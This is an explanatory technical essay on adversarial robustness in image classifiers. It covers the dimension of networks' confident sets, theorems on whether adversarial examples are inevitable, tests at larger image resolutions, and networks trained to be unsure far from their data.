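The threshold causes a different problem for CLIP. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against a short description, and noise scores about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, the set leaves out typical photographs of bedrooms, so it can hardly be regarded as CLIP's concept of a bedroom.

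### What people would accept

For the human side of the comparison, Salvatore and colleagues use the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions for natural images. That figure comes from photographs, but people recognise much more than photographs. A person would still see a cat in a photograph after any change of up to 8/255 to each of its 3,072 values, so the set of images that people call cats contains a small cube with all 3,072 dimensions around every photograph of a cat.

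A robust network's confident set must also include those cubes, so it cannot literally have 20 dimensions. The goal of matching human perception therefore only makes sense for a measure like the participation ratio, which such small changes barely affect. The important properties of the set are how far it extends and in which directions.

An earlier study suggests that the result depends heavily on the measure. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), who included two of the 2026 paper's three researchers, found a result of the opposite sign. They took a random flat slice through image space, passing through a training image of another class, and searched it for an image that the network would assign to the target class. If the slice needs $d^*$ dimensions for the search to succeed, the set of images assigned to the target class has about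 $3072 - d^*$ dimensions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the high-confidence set for every class also had a dimension above 3,000, but better networks had sets of higher dimension. The dimension rose with more training data and wider layers, and it fell when the training labels were random. It was also higher in networks that coped better with random noise and other image corruptions.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since Fort and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 50% and studied robustness to corruptions rather than to adversarial attacks. Still, their results make it hard to treat low dimension as a general sign of good perception, because a network that recognises more kinds of cat picture should have a larger cat set.

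The papers also report different participation ratios for the photographs in CIFAR-10 classes, 260 in the 2022 study and about 10 in the 2026 study. The later figure is more believable. The ratio cannot be 260 by the usual formula, because Fort and colleagues also report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class, which limits the ratio to 121. The discrepancy matters because, if 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images.

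Ensembles were the one exception to the 2022 trend. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the confident set, and for small ensembles the number of missing dimensions grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Far from the data, separately trained networks seem to be confident in different places, so their average is less often confident. This is expected from Gal and Smith's argument for Bayesian averaging, although ensembles have done much less well on perturbed photographs.

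### Theorems that apply to every classifier

Salvatore and colleagues think training could correct the effects of high dimension. Some earlier theorems seem to rule this out, because they show that in high-dimensional spaces every classifier has adversarial examples, however it is trained. These theorems rely on the concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any region that is not extremely small.

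Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to the cube of images. Suppose that a classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube, and that the probability density of real images of class $c$ is nowhere above $U$. (A uniform distribution over the cube has density 1.) Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

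$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a slip in the published exponent. In the proof, the part of the cube that gets a label other than $c$ fills at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure nearly everything lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. Images safe from attack must lie in what remains, whose volume is at most the fraction in the formula, so the share of class $c$ images that are safe is at most $U$ times that volume.

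For uniformly distributed images and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee is 99.3%, regardless of the number of pixels. A distance of 1 is small compared with the distance between random CIFAR-10-sized images in the cube, which is about 22.6.

Real images are far from uniformly distributed, and the theorem is extremely sensitive to this. If the images of a class leave 1% of each value's range unused but are otherwise spread evenly, they occupy $0.99^{3072}$ of the cube, and $U$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$. At the Euclidean distance that corresponds to 8/255 per value, the bound is then below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

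Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption. They supposed that a generator $g$ produces every natural image from a list $z$ of independent Gaussian numbers, and that moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. If no class makes up more than half of the images, a change of size $\eta$ within the images that $g$ can produce alters the label with probability at least

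$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If $L = 1$ and an image's squared length equals, on average, the number of values in it, a typical image with 10,000 values has a length of about 100. A change of 2% of that length is then enough.

This theorem would count against the idea that adversarial examples lie where data are rare. The generator can produce the altered image, so a model cannot reject it as outside the data. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers share many of these perturbations, which would explain some transfer between networks without relying on faint patterns in the data.

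But the result covers "any classifier", which includes human vision. If people resist small changes, as experiments on human perception mostly indicate, then no smooth generator with many Gaussian inputs can describe natural images. Fawzi and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a classifier is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ with error at most $\delta$, then for at least one class a share $1-\delta$ of the images must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of values in each image. This follows because removing a thin layer from the surface of a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume, and the robustly labelled images must all lie beneath that layer.

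Confining each class to a small region does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes might share the same region. Pal and colleagues showed that one exists if the regions are also far enough apart. Their proof assigns each class its region plus a margin, but it gives no method for finding those regions from training images.

### Tests with larger images

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much volume real classes occupy. They enclosed each class's images in a box aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Photographs of food and pictures made by image generators gave similar results.

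Even at 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about any realistic attack, because it could apply only to changes larger than about 28, more than the distance between two random images. The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had to expand a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering. But the example with 1% of the range shows that far weaker localisation would be enough.

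So the theorems do not prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for photographs, even though the networks in these experiments became easier to fool as the images grew. As image size increased from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20.

The increase is more moderate when the change is measured by its total Euclidean size, which rose by a factor of 1.3 for the generated pictures, 1.6 for the seeds and 2.6 for the food. Under the bounded-density theorem, a fixed size would be enough at every resolution. If a larger image only repeated each pixel of a smaller one, the required size would grow in proportion to the side length, here by a factor of 6.25. Shafahi and colleagues proved this for enlarged MNIST digits, and the results from their adversarially trained networks were consistent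 with the proof. Real photographs fall between these two cases.

Shafahi and colleagues argued that complex data makes networks easier to fool. They compared CIFAR-10 images with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have nearly the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks that aimed at a chosen class, and the results agree with one part of the 2026 theory of confident sets. If every class's region lies close to every image, forcing a particular wrong label should take a change not much larger than forcing any wrong label. For the seeds and the food, the change was almost twice as large at the smallest size and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as large at the largest. These attacks stopped when the label changed, so they don't measure how confident the network was.

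### Unsure almost everywhere

The theorems assume that a classifier labels every point. Shafahi and colleagues point out that they need not apply to a classifier with a "don't know" option, because the regions it labels may be very small. An attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region, and Chen and colleagues later measured this forced refusal.

A network whose confident regions are far from noise has to be unsure about almost all of image space. By the inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, a region that fills a millionth of the cube, whatever its shape, lies within distance 3 of at least 99.7% of all points. For half of all noise images to be more than 20 away, the region must fill less than one part in $10^{500}$. This supports the central intuition of Salvatore and colleagues better than their dimension counts do.

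Put that way, their finding matches the confidence reading's objection that an ordinary network is confident about images unlike anything in its training data, while a model with sound epistemic uncertainty would not be. The network labels the same noise images "cat" whether we call the fault a misaligned concept of "cat" or misplaced confidence in "cat". The two faults rise and fall together across the 18 networks, so we cannot use the correlation to distinguish them.

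A network can learn to be unsure far from its training data and still give confident wrong labels to perturbed images. The networks that Stutz and colleagues trained with fading targets rejected noise even under attack, but they often confidently mislabeled perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs.

Training a network to reject noise thus makes distance from noise a poor guide to distance from photographs. None of the 18 networks was trained with fading targets. Testing one that was, on both perturbed photographs and noise and with a threshold suited to its confidence, would show whether its confident regions have shrunk around the right images or only receded from the empty parts of the cube.
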